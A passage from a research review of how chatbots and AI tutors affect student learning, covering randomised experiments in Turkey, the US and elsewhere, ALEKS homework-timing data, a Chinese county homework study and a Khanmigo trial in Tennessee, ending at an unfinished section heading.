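If gaming caused most of the lost learning, stopping it should raise test scores. Scooter and the Help Tutor improved students' behaviour but not their scores, while ProgressTips raised scores without reducing gaming. Koedinger and colleagues accept that gaming may not directly cause poor learning. Students who stopped gaming may also have switched to something equally unhelpful, and all the trials were small or short. Still, the results suggest that teaching students the material they skipped helps more than just blocking gaming.

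*Effect of Gamification on Gamers*, a more recent study, similarly criticizes most attempts to deal with gaming for focusing on discouraging it instead of improving learning.

### What the logs made possible

A tutoring system can respond to gaming because it records each step and the skill it requires. It can discount answers that came from its own hints, give an exercise on exactly what the student skipped, as Scooter did, or show the teacher who has been gaming and where. Final answers alone would not be enough, because a student who gamed every step can finish with the same correct solution as one who worked it out.

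The logs still don't record help from outside the tutor, whether from a classmate or a chatbot. In the 2004 study, students who gamed more also talked more with the teacher or classmates about the work (correlation 0.37). Baker, Corbett and colleagues suggest these students may have been collecting answers, though teachers may also have gone to help when they noticed gaming.

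## Experiments that gave students an unrestricted chatbot

To get an answer from a tutoring system without working it out, a student has to click through hints or guess repeatedly, whereas a general-purpose chatbot gives the answer to anyone who asks. Since 2023, researchers have run experiments in which a randomly chosen group studies with an unrestricted chatbot and everyone then takes a test without one. Chatbot users did worse than the comparison group in some experiments, better in others, and about the same in the rest.

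### A mathematics experiment in Turkey

The best-known study, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), tested two chatbots on nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published it in 2025. An earlier working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the method in detail.

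About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 had four 90-minute sessions in the autumn term of 2023, covering roughly 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic on the board, students worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely matched one of the practice problems. Both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades, so students had a reason to get the practice problems right by any means.

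The researchers assigned each class to one of three groups. The school places students in ordinary classes at random, so this comes close to assigning each student individually. The main analysis covered 839 students and excluded the honours classes, which the school fills differently. One group practised with only the textbook and course notes. The other two also had laptops with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.

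The first chatbot, GPT Base, had the text of the problem and a short instruction to tutor the student and "follow the student's instructions carefully". It behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT and usually gave students an answer when they asked for one.

The second, GPT Tutor, had guardrails. It was instructed to ask for the student's work first, to begin with as little help as possible and never to give the full solution. Its instructions also included the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes. In one problem, students had to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0, which has a slope of 2/3. If a student gave the slope as 2, GPT Tutor was supposed to warn that the equation was not yet in the form that shows the slope. A Cognitive Tutor has similar knowledge in its rules, but for GPT Tutor, teachers wrote it out separately for each problem.

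The table shows average scores out of 100. The scores for the two chatbot groups are the comparison group's average plus the estimated effect of the chatbot.

| Group | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127%, but exam scores were almost the same as in the comparison group.

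The 17% loss is 5.4 points on the 100-point scale, but the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 points. The 5.4-point estimate adjusts for students' earlier grades, their teachers and the graders. A simpler comparison, which the researchers had planned in advance, gives a loss of 3.5 points, or about 11%. Both estimates are statistically significant. For GPT Tutor, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2.

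The GPT Tutor classes had the same laptops as the classes with the unrestricted chatbot, and did not do noticeably worse in the exam than the comparison group, which had no laptops. This suggests that the laptops themselves were not a distraction.

### Copying or bad advice

Students used the two chatbots differently. In the message logs from the first session, 38% of students' opening messages to GPT Base repeated the question and another 29% asked for the answer. By the fourth session these shares were 26% and 36%. Students using GPT Tutor also began by repeating the question (31%), but by the fourth session their most common opening messages were an attempted answer (24%) and a request for help (22%). They also sent more messages per problem than students using GPT Base. Since the classes were randomly assigned, the chatbots probably caused this difference in behaviour.

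GPT Base was also often wrong. When Bastani and colleagues asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. It used a wrong method in 42% of its replies and made an arithmetic mistake in 8%. GPT Tutor had the correct solutions, so the two chatbots differed in accuracy as well as in how readily they gave answers, and the exam results alone can't show which difference mattered.

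Bastani and colleagues compared individual problems to tell whether students had learned wrong methods from GPT Base or had copied its answers. If they had learned wrong methods, they should have done especially badly on exam problems that matched the practice problems GPT Base got wrong. Their practice scores were much lower on those problems, but their scores on the matching exam problems were hardly any lower. GPT Base's arithmetic mistakes also hurt practice scores about as much as its wrong methods did, even though high-school students should find arithmetic mistakes easier to spot. They conclude that most students were copying.

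The logs support that conclusion, but the problem-by-problem analysis does not rule out that GPT Base's errors also contributed. When GPT Base always solved the practice problem correctly, the estimated loss on the matching exam problem was 3.5 points, which is about two-thirds of the overall loss and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Copying could therefore explain most of the harm, and bad advice could have added to it.

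Students who had used GPT Base didn't notice the harm, rating their learning and exam performance no lower than the comparison group rated its own. GPT Tutor students thought they had done better than the comparison group, although they hadn't. Knowledge at Wharton, the online journal of Hamsa Bastani's business school, reports that even high achievers were too optimistic. Alp Sungu, one of the study's lead authors, said in PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that he hadn't expected AI to harm learning.

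Both chatbots narrowed the spread of practice scores within classes, but the spread of exam scores was about the same as without a chatbot. A teacher who saw only the practice scores might have wrongly concluded that weaker students were catching up.

### When the chatbot is always right

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, used a chatbot that gave correct answers. It ran on GPT-5, and the researchers gave it the solution to every problem in advance. They ran three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research studies.

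Participants in the first two experiments solved fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. In the third, they answered reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college admissions test. The chatbot group had GPT-5 beside the problems and could type "answer?" to get a solution. After 12 problems in the first experiment, 11 in the second and 5 in the third, the chatbot group lost access to it without warning. Everyone then did three more problems alone.

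Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers. Liu and colleagues therefore treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: chatbot group / comparison group | Skipped: chatbot group / comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 307 | 57% / 73% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
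| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could meet this threshold by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check excluded 41 of the 163 people in the comparison group and only 6 of the 191 in the chatbot group, so the comparison group lost many of its weakest members.

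In the second experiment, everyone took a short test before anyone got the chatbot, and the researchers used that test to decide whom to exclude instead. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar of worked solutions and removed it at the same point as the chatbot. The gap in correct answers shrank from 16 percentage points to 6 (about a fifth of a problem per person). It was still statistically significant, but the gap in skipping was not.

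These results are better evidence that unassisted performance fell than that persistence fell. Skipped problems count as unsolved, so extra skipping could explain at most about half of the gap in correct answers. The rest comes from people who tried problems and got them wrong.

In the second experiment, 61% of the chatbot group said they had used the chatbot mainly for answers, and these students solved 65% of the final problems. Students in the group who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group's 77%. Those who had been given the chatbot but had not used it solved 89%.

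This pattern is consistent with the idea that asking for answers causes the harm, but people chose how to use the chatbot, so the groups may have already differed. People who ignored the chatbot did much the same task as the comparison group and still scored 12 points higher, so they were probably better at fractions, or more motivated, from the start. The early test found no significant differences between the groups, but it had only three easy problems and could have missed them.

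Liu and colleagues worry that daily AI use could reduce people's persistence over months or years, but their experiments lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately after they lost access to the chatbot. Some of the drop may have been a brief reluctance to do by hand what the chatbot had just been doing, especially since participants weren't paid for correct answers.

### Undergraduates who learned more with ChatGPT

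Access to an ordinary chatbot raised test scores in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), an experiment with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Each student learned about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing, topics few of them knew much about. They had up to 35 minutes to study the topic and write an essay of about 500 words.

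Students in one group could use any AI tool and had ChatGPT, with GPT-4o, open on their computers. The others could use ordinary websites but no AI. Everyone did the same introductory reading and then took a five-question test without any resources. About a week later, they took a ten-question test and wrote another essay, again without help. The researchers had not told them about these later assessments.

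On the first test, the comparison group averaged 56.3%, and students with AI access scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 SD). A week later, the comparison group averaged 50.0%, and the AI group scored 3.9 points higher (0.21 SD), a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068). About 30% of students with access didn't use AI, so the estimated effect on those who did is larger, at 0.41 SD on the first test and 0.30 SD a week later.

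Some of the immediate gain may be due to cheating. Students with AI access were 9.6 percentage points more likely to report breaking the rules during the first test. Excluding everyone who admitted breaking the rules reduces the effect from 0.28 to 0.15 SD, while excluding only those whom supervisors caught reduces it to 0.24 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so its smaller and less certain effect is the better measure of learning.

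These figures come from the October 2026 revision. In the July version, Contractor and Reyes reported an immediate effect of 0.27 SD, about three-quarters of which remained a week later. In the revised analysis, about half of the immediate effect remained.

Graders also rated the AI group's first essays 0.34 SD higher, but ChatGPT had written parts of some of them. The essays from a week later are more informative because students wrote them alone. The AI group scored 0.24 SD higher on those (p = 0.083).

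Contractor and Reyes suggest that students with AI access learned more because they spent their time differently. Both groups worked for about 33 of the 35 minutes, but students with access spent slightly less of that time writing and slightly more reading and searching. In the chat logs, students most often asked ChatGPT to explain concepts. Students with access also enjoyed the work more.

A research assistant read the conversations and classified 61% of the AI users as working with ChatGPT, 9% as having it do the work and 27% as doing both. Students who had ChatGPT do the work handed in much better essays in the first session, but a week later their unaided essays were no better than the comparison group's. Those who worked with it were still ahead on the test.

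This comparison is fragile because 9% of the AI users is only about seven students. The July version classified users differently and put 32% of them in the group that had ChatGPT do the work. Students also chose how to use the chatbot, as they did in the fractions experiment.

Unlike the Turkish students, the undergraduates who had access to AI judged its effect fairly accurately. After the second test, they thought access had added 3.0 percentage points to their score, and the estimated effect was 3.9 points. Students without access thought it would have added 25.5 points.

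### Experiments with no overall effect

*Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?* (Franco, Irmert and Isaksson, 2026) found no overall effect of AI on learning in a laboratory experiment with 572 students. The students studied an unfamiliar topic with practice questions, then took an exam without AI. While studying, one group could only browse the web, the second could also use a chatbot, and the third had a chatbot and guidance on using it.

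Students with AI attempted fewer practice questions than students without it but did about as well in the exam. They may have learned something from the chatbot that made up for the lost practice. Among AI users, those who pasted more of the practice questions into the chatbot attempted more questions but did worse in the exam. Contractor and Reyes, who also discuss this experiment, report that the students who pasted the most scored below the average for students without AI.

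The effects also varied between students. Women with high grades seemed to benefit most from the guided chatbot, and they pasted the fewest questions. The effects on men and on students with low grades were weaker and sometimes negative. Franco and colleagues conclude that AI may widen existing gaps in education. Their concern is reasonable, but the subgroup pattern comes from one experiment and needs confirmation, and their analysis of the pasted questions was exploratory.

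Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, also found no overall effect in two laboratory experiments that paid students according to their performance. One would expect this result if some students learned from the chatbot's explanations while others skipped the practice.

### What separates harm from gain

Skills such as solving equations improve mainly through practice, and a student who copies a solution misses that practice. But a student can learn many facts about carbon capture from a clear explanation. This difference helps explain why chatbots harmed performance in the Turkish classes and the fractions experiments but helped the undergraduates at Middlebury.

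This distinction in subject matter doesn't explain every result. Franco and colleagues' students were also learning about a new topic, but they gained nothing on average. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Learning not cheating* that AI assistance can improve skill development rather than hinder it.

It probably matters more whether the chatbot can do the work that prepares students for the test. In Turkey, the practice problems closely resembled the exam, so a student who got the answers from GPT Base earned marks for the practice but missed the preparation. The undergraduates at Middlebury could have ChatGPT write their essay, but the test was about the topic, which they could also learn in other ways. A student who let ChatGPT draft a paragraph could spend the time saved on reading. Franco and colleagues' experiment falls between these two, since the topic was new but the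 chatbot could answer the practice questions.

Contractor and Reyes describe this trade-off with a simple economic model. A chatbot that explains the material makes each minute of reading more productive, so students learn more and have a reason to read more. A chatbot that writes the essay removes part of the reward for knowing the material, so students put less effort into both reading and writing. The overall result depends on which effect is larger and on how much students value the knowledge itself, since those who care only about the essay mark have little reason not to have the chatbot write it.

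The best evidence on how students use a chatbot comes from experiments that randomly assigned them to different ways of using the same AI tool. Contractor and Reyes found six of them:

| What steered students towards doing the work themselves | Gain in test scores over the same tool without it |
|---|---|
| Structured sequence of prompts | 0.78 SD |
| Written guidance | 0.22 SD |
| Tutoring instructions and teachers' notes (the Turkish experiment) | 0.18 SD |
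| Requirement to take notes | 0.13 to 0.14 SD |
| Step-by-step tutor compared with ChatGPT | no clear difference |
| Written guidance (Franco and colleagues) | no clear difference |

Four of the six found a gain, so how students use a chatbot seems to affect what they learn. The size of the gain varies widely, and the comparisons don't all isolate the same thing. For example, taking notes helps people learn even without a chatbot, and GPT Tutor was more accurate than GPT Base as well as less likely to give answers. The gains are also relative to the unrestricted tool. In Turkey, the 0.18 SD gain only brought students back to about where they would have been without a chatbot.

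In an experiment described in the research blog post *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, students with unrestricted access to an AI tutor learned more than students with restricted access. The experiment restricted only when students could use the tutor, not the help it gave them. Students with unrestricted access gradually worked the tutor into their studying with short, frequent questions, while the others sent bursts of messages as soon as they got access. The benefits were largest for students who knew little about the subject and for those less prone to procrastination and distraction.

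The Middlebury experiment also removed one of the main temptations of a chatbot, finishing early, because students had little else to do with the 35 minutes and knew a test was coming. Contractor and Reyes warn that students doing ordinary coursework may use AI to spend less time on it, as happened in Chinese homework records described in PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores*. But the sessions in Turkey also had a set length, and that was not enough to prevent harm.

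### More accurate models

Current chatbots make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did in 2023, so the Turkish results may not fully apply to them. Greater accuracy makes students less likely to learn a wrong method, but it also makes copying a more reliable way to finish the work.

In the Turkish experiment, GPT Base raised students' practice scores by an estimated 36 points out of 100 on problems it always solved correctly, compared with an average of 14 points across all problems. The corresponding estimated exam loss was 3.5 points, compared with 5.4 across all problems. A more accurate version might therefore have lowered exam scores somewhat less while raising practice scores much more. This is an extrapolation, since the problems GPT Base always solved correctly may differ from the others in ways the analysis could not account for.

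Liu and colleagues' experiments are more direct evidence that accuracy doesn't remove the harm, because their chatbot had the correct solutions and people still did worse once it was taken away. The experiments didn't include a less accurate chatbot for comparison, so we can't tell from them whether accuracy made copying more common. It might not have made much difference, since the Turkish logs show that most students there asked for answers even though GPT Base got about half of them wrong.

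*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant difference between the effects of ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 on learning, even though ChatGPT-4 reasons better. It suggests one possible reason is that the tasks in the studies rarely needed the newer model's abilities. This is plausible when the chatbot explains introductory material, but less so for the Turkish mathematics problems, which even GPT-4 often got wrong. Because both models are old, the result is also weak evidence about current ones, which can do nearly any homework from school or an introductory college course.

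Better accuracy should help most when students ask for explanations, because a beginner reading about CRISPR is unlikely to notice an error. A student can check an answer such as x = 5 by putting it back into the equation. For students who want only the answer, a more accurate chatbot mainly reduces the risk of getting a wrong one.

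## Chatbot use outside the lesson: evidence from homework and practice records

In the experiments above, researchers decided who got a chatbot and when to take it away. At home, a student can open a chatbot alongside a tutoring system, paste each problem into the chatbot and type its answer into the tutor. Even careful limits on hints don't prevent this, because the student never has to ask for one. Students can do the same with an online quiz, a worksheet or a tutor with guardrails.

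Chatbots let students copy homework answers without needing a classmate who has already done the work. Two large studies from 2026 looked for the effects of chatbots in ordinary school records, one using data from American mathematics software and the other using homework and exam marks from a county in China. Neither study had direct data on chatbot use, so both had to infer it from other evidence.

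### Word problems and graph problems in ALEKS

ALEKS is mathematics software that estimates what each student knows and chooses topics to match. More than four million students a year use it, from fifth grade to college, according to FutureEd's *From the Field*. Its owner, the publisher McGraw Hill, added no AI tutoring or AI hints after ChatGPT came out, so any change in how students used ALEKS probably came from outside the software.

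*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of ALEKS problem. Word problems, such as those about mixing two solutions, are all text, so a student can paste one into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. Graph problems are much harder to give to a chatbot because the student has to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. If students were using chatbots, they should have sped up mainly on word problems, and only after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, whereas students who had become quicker or less patient in general should have sped up on both kinds.

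The researchers had records of 3.2 million attempts from 2015 to 2025. One researcher sorted 100 problems by type, and a language model that matched 86% of those labels sorted the rest. Sorting mistakes would mix the two groups, which should make any difference between them look smaller.

They then averaged the time students spent on each topic in each quarter of the year, and fitted this equation:

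average log time = topic's usual level + quarter's general level + β × (quarters since ChatGPT's release, for word problems only)

The first term accounts for some topics taking longer than others, and the second accounts for anything that affected both kinds of problem in a given quarter. β is the extra change per quarter on word problems. For college students it was −0.0284, or about 2.8% less time each quarter. Over eleven quarters this compounds to e^(11 × −0.0284), or 0.73, so a word problem that would have taken ten minutes took a little over seven.

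| Students | Change in time on word problems, relative to graph problems | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| College | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

These percentages are estimates for the end of the eleven quarters. When the researchers fitted a single drop instead of a steady decline, the estimated drop was 10% in college and 14% in high school.

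The differences between age groups make sense if chatbots are the cause, because older students do more of their work alone and online. A change in ALEKS itself would be unlikely to speed up 17-year-olds on word problems without affecting ten-year-olds.

Before ChatGPT, high-school and college students had been getting slightly slower on word problems relative to graph problems, by 0.5% and 0.7% per quarter respectively. If that trend would have continued without ChatGPT, the true declines are larger, at 37% and 36%. But the trend was partly cyclical, so the researchers sensibly kept the smaller estimates.

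### The same kinds of question under supervision

More than 400 American colleges use a version of ALEKS to place new students in mathematics courses. Some students take the test at home, and others at a testing centre with a proctor. Rismanchian and colleagues compared 12.2 million response times from the two settings. After ChatGPT's release, the time students at home spent on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems. At testing centres, this relative time did not change, with a margin of about 3% either way. If students had themselves become faster at word problems, they would have been faster at testing centres too.

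It is harder to tell whether students also learned less. They usually take the placement test once at home, practise in ALEKS and then take the test again. About one question in 30 is an extra that the software picks at random. The researchers used only these questions from the second test, because the software gives stronger and weaker students different questions for the rest. This left 6,698 supervised responses to 66 questions.

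The odds of a correct answer on supervised word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems over the eleven quarters. For a student with a 60% chance of answering correctly, a 25% cut in the odds lowers that chance to 53%. The estimate is imprecise, and the true figure for this student could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to just under 60%.

At home, the odds of a correct answer on word problems rose by 85%, enough to raise a student's chance of answering correctly from 60% to about 74%. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use could explain why performance rose at home but fell under supervision. I think the rise at home is evidence that students used chatbots during the test, since it is hard to explain otherwise, but the fall under supervision could have a separate cause. If recent students read less well, for example, they would do worse on word problems at a testing centre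 and could still get the answers from a chatbot at home.

The researchers found no sign of an earlier decline in the supervised answers, but those records begin in mid-2020, little more than two years before ChatGPT, and the pandemic disrupted much of that time. The practice records and the placement tests also come from different groups of students, so the researchers could not check whether the students who copied answers in practice later failed similar questions on the tests. The evidence that students used chatbots to get through word problems is therefore much stronger than the evidence of how much this harmed their learning.

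Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, and the fifth has interned there. It isn't obvious which result the company would have preferred. A software company might like to blame chatbots for weak results, but the study also implies that colleges shouldn't trust placement tests that students take at home. The authors offer anonymised data on request, and a reanalysis by people unconnected to the company would be valuable.

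University grades show a similar split between supervised and unsupervised work. Igor Chirikov examined grades in 319 courses from 2018 to 2025, according to The Decoder's *AI is inflating student grades and the effect points to outsourced work*. In courses with a lot of writing and coding, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points after ChatGPT's release, an increase driven by homework grades rather than exam scores.

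### Homework in a Chinese county

In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) asked students about AI and also had the same students' exam results. They used up to 30 months of records on 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12, about 90% of the secondary-school students in a county in central China. The students took closed-book exams in every subject each month and submitted weekly homework on a digital platform, which recorded when they opened and handed in each assignment.

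In June 2025, the local education bureau asked the students when they had first used generative AI. About 80% had started by then, and adoption had sped up in September 2024 and January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released new models. Because students started in different months, the researchers could compare each group of starters with students who never started:

effect = (change in starters' scores since the month before they started) − (change in never-users' scores over the same months)

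This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed gap between the two groups and anything that affects both equally, such as a hard exam. It assumes that without AI, both groups' scores would have changed by the same amount. The researchers set the average score of students not using AI at 100. If students who start using AI fall from 100 to 80 while those who never use it stay at 100, the effect is −20%.

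Six to ten months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher and their monthly exam scores were 20% lower. They were spending about 45 minutes on an assignment, down from 64. The exam loss grew for roughly six months and then levelled off. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that the Chinese students needed time to learn how to get their homework done with general-purpose chatbots. In the Turkish experiment, GPT Base lowered scores within a single session, but that chatbot came with the problems already loaded.

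Scores also fell on the entrance exams for high school and university, which outside experts set and mark. Among students who had used AI for at least two years, the estimated losses were 24% on the high-school exam and 18% on the university exam. *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* (Riley, 2026) mistakenly reports these as declines in overall student performance. The average loss among all AI users was about 7% on each exam, because most had started much more recently. The entrance-exam estimates are less reliable than the monthly ones because students take each exam only once and the researchers could not check for earlier trends.

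### Who lost most

Students who didn't use AI generally spent at least 50 minutes on an assignment. Strömberg and colleagues therefore counted AI users who finished in less than 50 minutes as outsourcing their homework, meaning that the chatbot did some or all of it. Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81% met this definition, and 50% finished in under 45 minutes, which the researchers called full outsourcing. These students got high marks for homework and very low marks in exams.

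AI users who spent 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment did about as well in exams as non-users who took equally long. They also got higher homework marks, so they were probably using AI for at least some of the work. Before they started using AI, their exam scores were about average. Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, suggests that they used AI for help rather than to offload the work.

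That may be true, but these students chose how long to spend on homework, and a parent who supervises homework might both prevent copying and make sure the student revises for exams. Strömberg and colleagues warn against treating the link between homework time and exam scores as causal. Even these more careful users did no better in exams than non-users who worked as long, so the study provides little evidence that chatbots helped anyone learn more.

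The time students saved, two to three hours a week or 5% to 6% of their total study time, also seems too small to explain a 20% fall in exam scores. Strömberg and colleagues point out that homework makes students practise recalling what they have learned, which teaches more than most other uses of the time. They also think that students who outsource the main weekend assignments probably outsource smaller tasks too, and may then take in less in class. This is plausible, but they had no records of the smaller tasks.

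The table shows how the loss in monthly exam scores varied.

| Students or subject | Loss after 6–10 months |
|---|---|
| Use AI for up to an hour a week | 5% |
| Use AI for five hours a week or more | 30% |
| Lower secondary school | 24% |
| Upper secondary school | 17% |
| Top third in earlier exams | 24% |
| Bottom third in earlier exams | 16% |
| Social sciences | 27% |
| Science and mathematics | 22% |
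| English | 17% |
| Chinese | 9% |

Heavy users lost more than light users, as one would expect if AI caused the harm, although the two groups may differ in other ways. More surprisingly, the strongest students lost the most. Perhaps they had been learning more from their homework.

### Doubts about the Chinese estimates

Students had to remember when they first used AI, in some cases more than two years later. Teachers told them to check the registration dates in their apps, but nobody knows how many did. Strömberg and colleagues reply that if the reported dates had been too late, exam scores would have started falling before those dates, and the scores did not. Dates that were too early would make the loss seem to build up more slowly, but would not change its eventual size.

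These replies don't cover every kind of error. A student whose marks had suddenly dropped might later recall their heavy AI use as starting then, which would produce a sharp fall at the reported date even if AI had little to do with it.

A more serious problem is that one of the groups in the study reported starting in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release. Doubao, one of the most popular chatbots in the county, came out in August 2023. Weaker language models existed in 2022, but it is hard to see how schoolchildren could have used them to outsource their homework. Yet the estimated loss for students who reported starting around then was already about 25% in early 2023. If they had actually started later, their scores should have fallen later too, so either something else lowered those scores or there is an error in the data.

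The students who never used AI are a reasonable comparison group because, before the others started using it, the two groups had nearly identical exam scores, homework scores and homework times. They were also similar in sex, family income and most other characteristics. The results barely changed when the comparison group also included students who had not yet started using AI.

Some of the students who said they never used AI may have hidden their use, especially as the survey came through their teachers. Rismanchian and colleagues describe a study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those with clear signs of AI use denied it. Hidden users would have lowered the comparison group's exam scores, so the true loss would be larger than the estimate.

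Another possibility is that something else in a student's life both lowered their marks and led them to use AI. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* gives the example of parents who leave to find work elsewhere, which often hurts their children's schoolwork. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five students in the sample saw their marks fall by more than 20% over six months while not using AI. Hardly anyone used AI in 2022 and 2023, so if such disruptions were common, similar drops should have appeared in those years.

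This is a strong argument against shocks as the main explanation. The World Bank accepts it but allows that shocks may have played a small part. The data also look unusually tidy, because among thousands of teenagers one would expect illness, family trouble or loss of interest to cause more than five large drops.

Teachers who write the monthly exams might also have made them easier or harder as more of their students used AI. The researchers therefore checked exams that were the same in every school in the county, and found a similar loss of about 23%. Students who never used AI did no worse in classes with many AI users, so the AI users do not seem to have harmed their classmates' results.

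The size of the loss is still hard to believe. The 20% fall equals 1.4 SD, partly because averaging marks across seven to nine subjects narrows the spread of scores. The World Bank calls this "extraordinarily large" and compares it with a gain of 0.31 SD in a leading study of AI tutoring in Nigeria. In mathematics alone the loss was 0.84 SD, several times the loss from GPT Base in Turkey. The Chinese students used AI for months and for all kinds of homework, which could explain a larger loss than in Turkey, but probably not one this much larger.

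I trust the direction of the Chinese result more than its size. The randomised experiment in Turkey found the same pattern, and the ALEKS records show students rushing through exactly the problems they could paste into a chatbot. The 20% loss needs to be confirmed in another county, preferably with app records instead of remembered dates.

### Whether the harm is growing or shrinking

The estimated loss five months after starting to use AI fell from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% in June 2025. Chatbots improved a great deal over that period, so their better answers did not increase the loss per user. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students or teachers were adapting. They found the same decline when they followed a single group of students over time, which suggests that changes in who took up AI do not fully explain it. But this group reported starting in October 2022, which weakens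 the check.

In ALEKS, by contrast, the gap between word problems and graph problems kept growing until the records ended in 2025. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the Chinese estimate is the loss for each student who uses AI, while the ALEKS estimate covers all students, including those who don't. If more students used chatbots, the gap in ALEKS would widen even if each one were affected less.

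Similarly, Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI lowered the average exam score of all students in the Chinese county by 3.4% over the first two school years, but by 9.9% by June 2025, as far more students took it up.

Teachers could easily miss a loss like this. Each teacher usually sees a student's marks in only one subject, where a drop of 20% is not very rare even without AI, and the student's homework looks better than before. Among AI users with above-average homework marks, those with the highest homework marks tended to have the lowest exam marks.

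### What this does to mastery estimates

A teacher who doubts a student's homework can give the class a test on paper, but tutoring software usually has only the student's answers. In the earlier knowledge-tracing example, two copied answers were enough for the software to rate a skill as mastered. ALEKS uses a different method to estimate what students know, but it also depends on the answers being their own work. Rismanchian and colleagues warn that ALEKS may otherwise overestimate what students know and then choose the wrong topics for them, though they did not measure how often this happens.

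Designers could raise the guess rate so that the software treats each correct answer as weaker evidence that the student knows the rule. If half of the students who don't know the rule in that example copy the answer, the guess rate rises from 0.20 to 0.60. Out of 100 students, 36 get the step right because they know the rule, and another 36 get it right by copying or guessing. Only half of the correct answers now come from students who know the rule, compared with three-quarters before.

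With the higher guess rate, a student would need six correct answers in a row, instead of two, to reach the 0.95 threshold. This would triple the work for honest students, while students using a chatbot would copy six answers.

Response times might help the software spot copying, since a student who pastes a long word problem into a chatbot can answer suspiciously fast. But students who have mastered a skill also answer fast, and those who copy can avoid suspicion by waiting a minute before typing the answer.

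Supervised tests are more reliable. A school could have students answer a few questions in class before the software lets them move on. Rismanchian and colleagues think that supervising everything would be impractical and would burden poorly funded institutions most. They instead recommend more problems that students can't easily hand to a chatbot, such as the graph problems in ALEKS. They acknowledge that this may not work for long. AI models are getting better at interpreting images and operating a web browser, so students may soon be able to hand over the graph problems too.

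## What students do with an AI tutor offered in a school or course

Students who copy homework from a chatbot have usually found the chatbot themselves. Schools and universities also offer their own AI tutors, which are free to students and connected to the coursework. Some of these tutors withhold answers. In several trials published in 2026, most students hardly used the tutors they were offered.

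### Khanmigo in Tennessee

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports the longest of these trials, which covered the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The trial tested Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutor with guardrails, on students who were behind in mathematics. These students already attended a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes with a teacher, in groups of about four to eight.

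In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend the sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. Counting each grade in each school as one group, 28 of the 53 groups got the programme and 25 did not. Khan Academy used each student's latest score on MAP, the district's standardized test, to choose exercises at the right level. Students could open Khanmigo from a chat icon on the exercise page, near buttons with suggested requests. It replied with hints and questions and did not supply answers.

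The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons. In 14 of the 18 schools, these included other practice software, such as IXL or Zearn, but no conversational AI. The trial therefore compares a whole programme with what the schools were already doing. It can't isolate Khanmigo's effect, because the students who got it also got different exercises.

The table shows effects on MAP scores in standard deviations.

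| | First year | Second year | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of assignment to the programme | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Share of terms that assigned students spent in remedial sessions | 84% | 61% | 72% |
| Implied effect of a full year of participation | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

The last row differs from the first because students left the remedial sessions once their scores improved. Oreopoulos and Low kept these students in the analysis because dropping them would have removed the ones who had responded best. The average therefore includes students who were no longer using the programme. To estimate the effect of a full year, the researchers essentially divided the average effect by the share of time students took part (0.084 ÷ 0.61, or about 0.14). This assumes that students got no further benefit after they left, and the estimate is too high if they did.

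The estimates are also imprecise. The second-year average could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.17, and the difference between the two years may be due to chance. Because Khan Academy used MAP scores to choose the exercises, the practice may have suited that test unusually well. Results from Tennessee's state test, which has no connection to the software, would help settle this, but the August 2026 paper did not yet include them.

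### Whether the AI added anything

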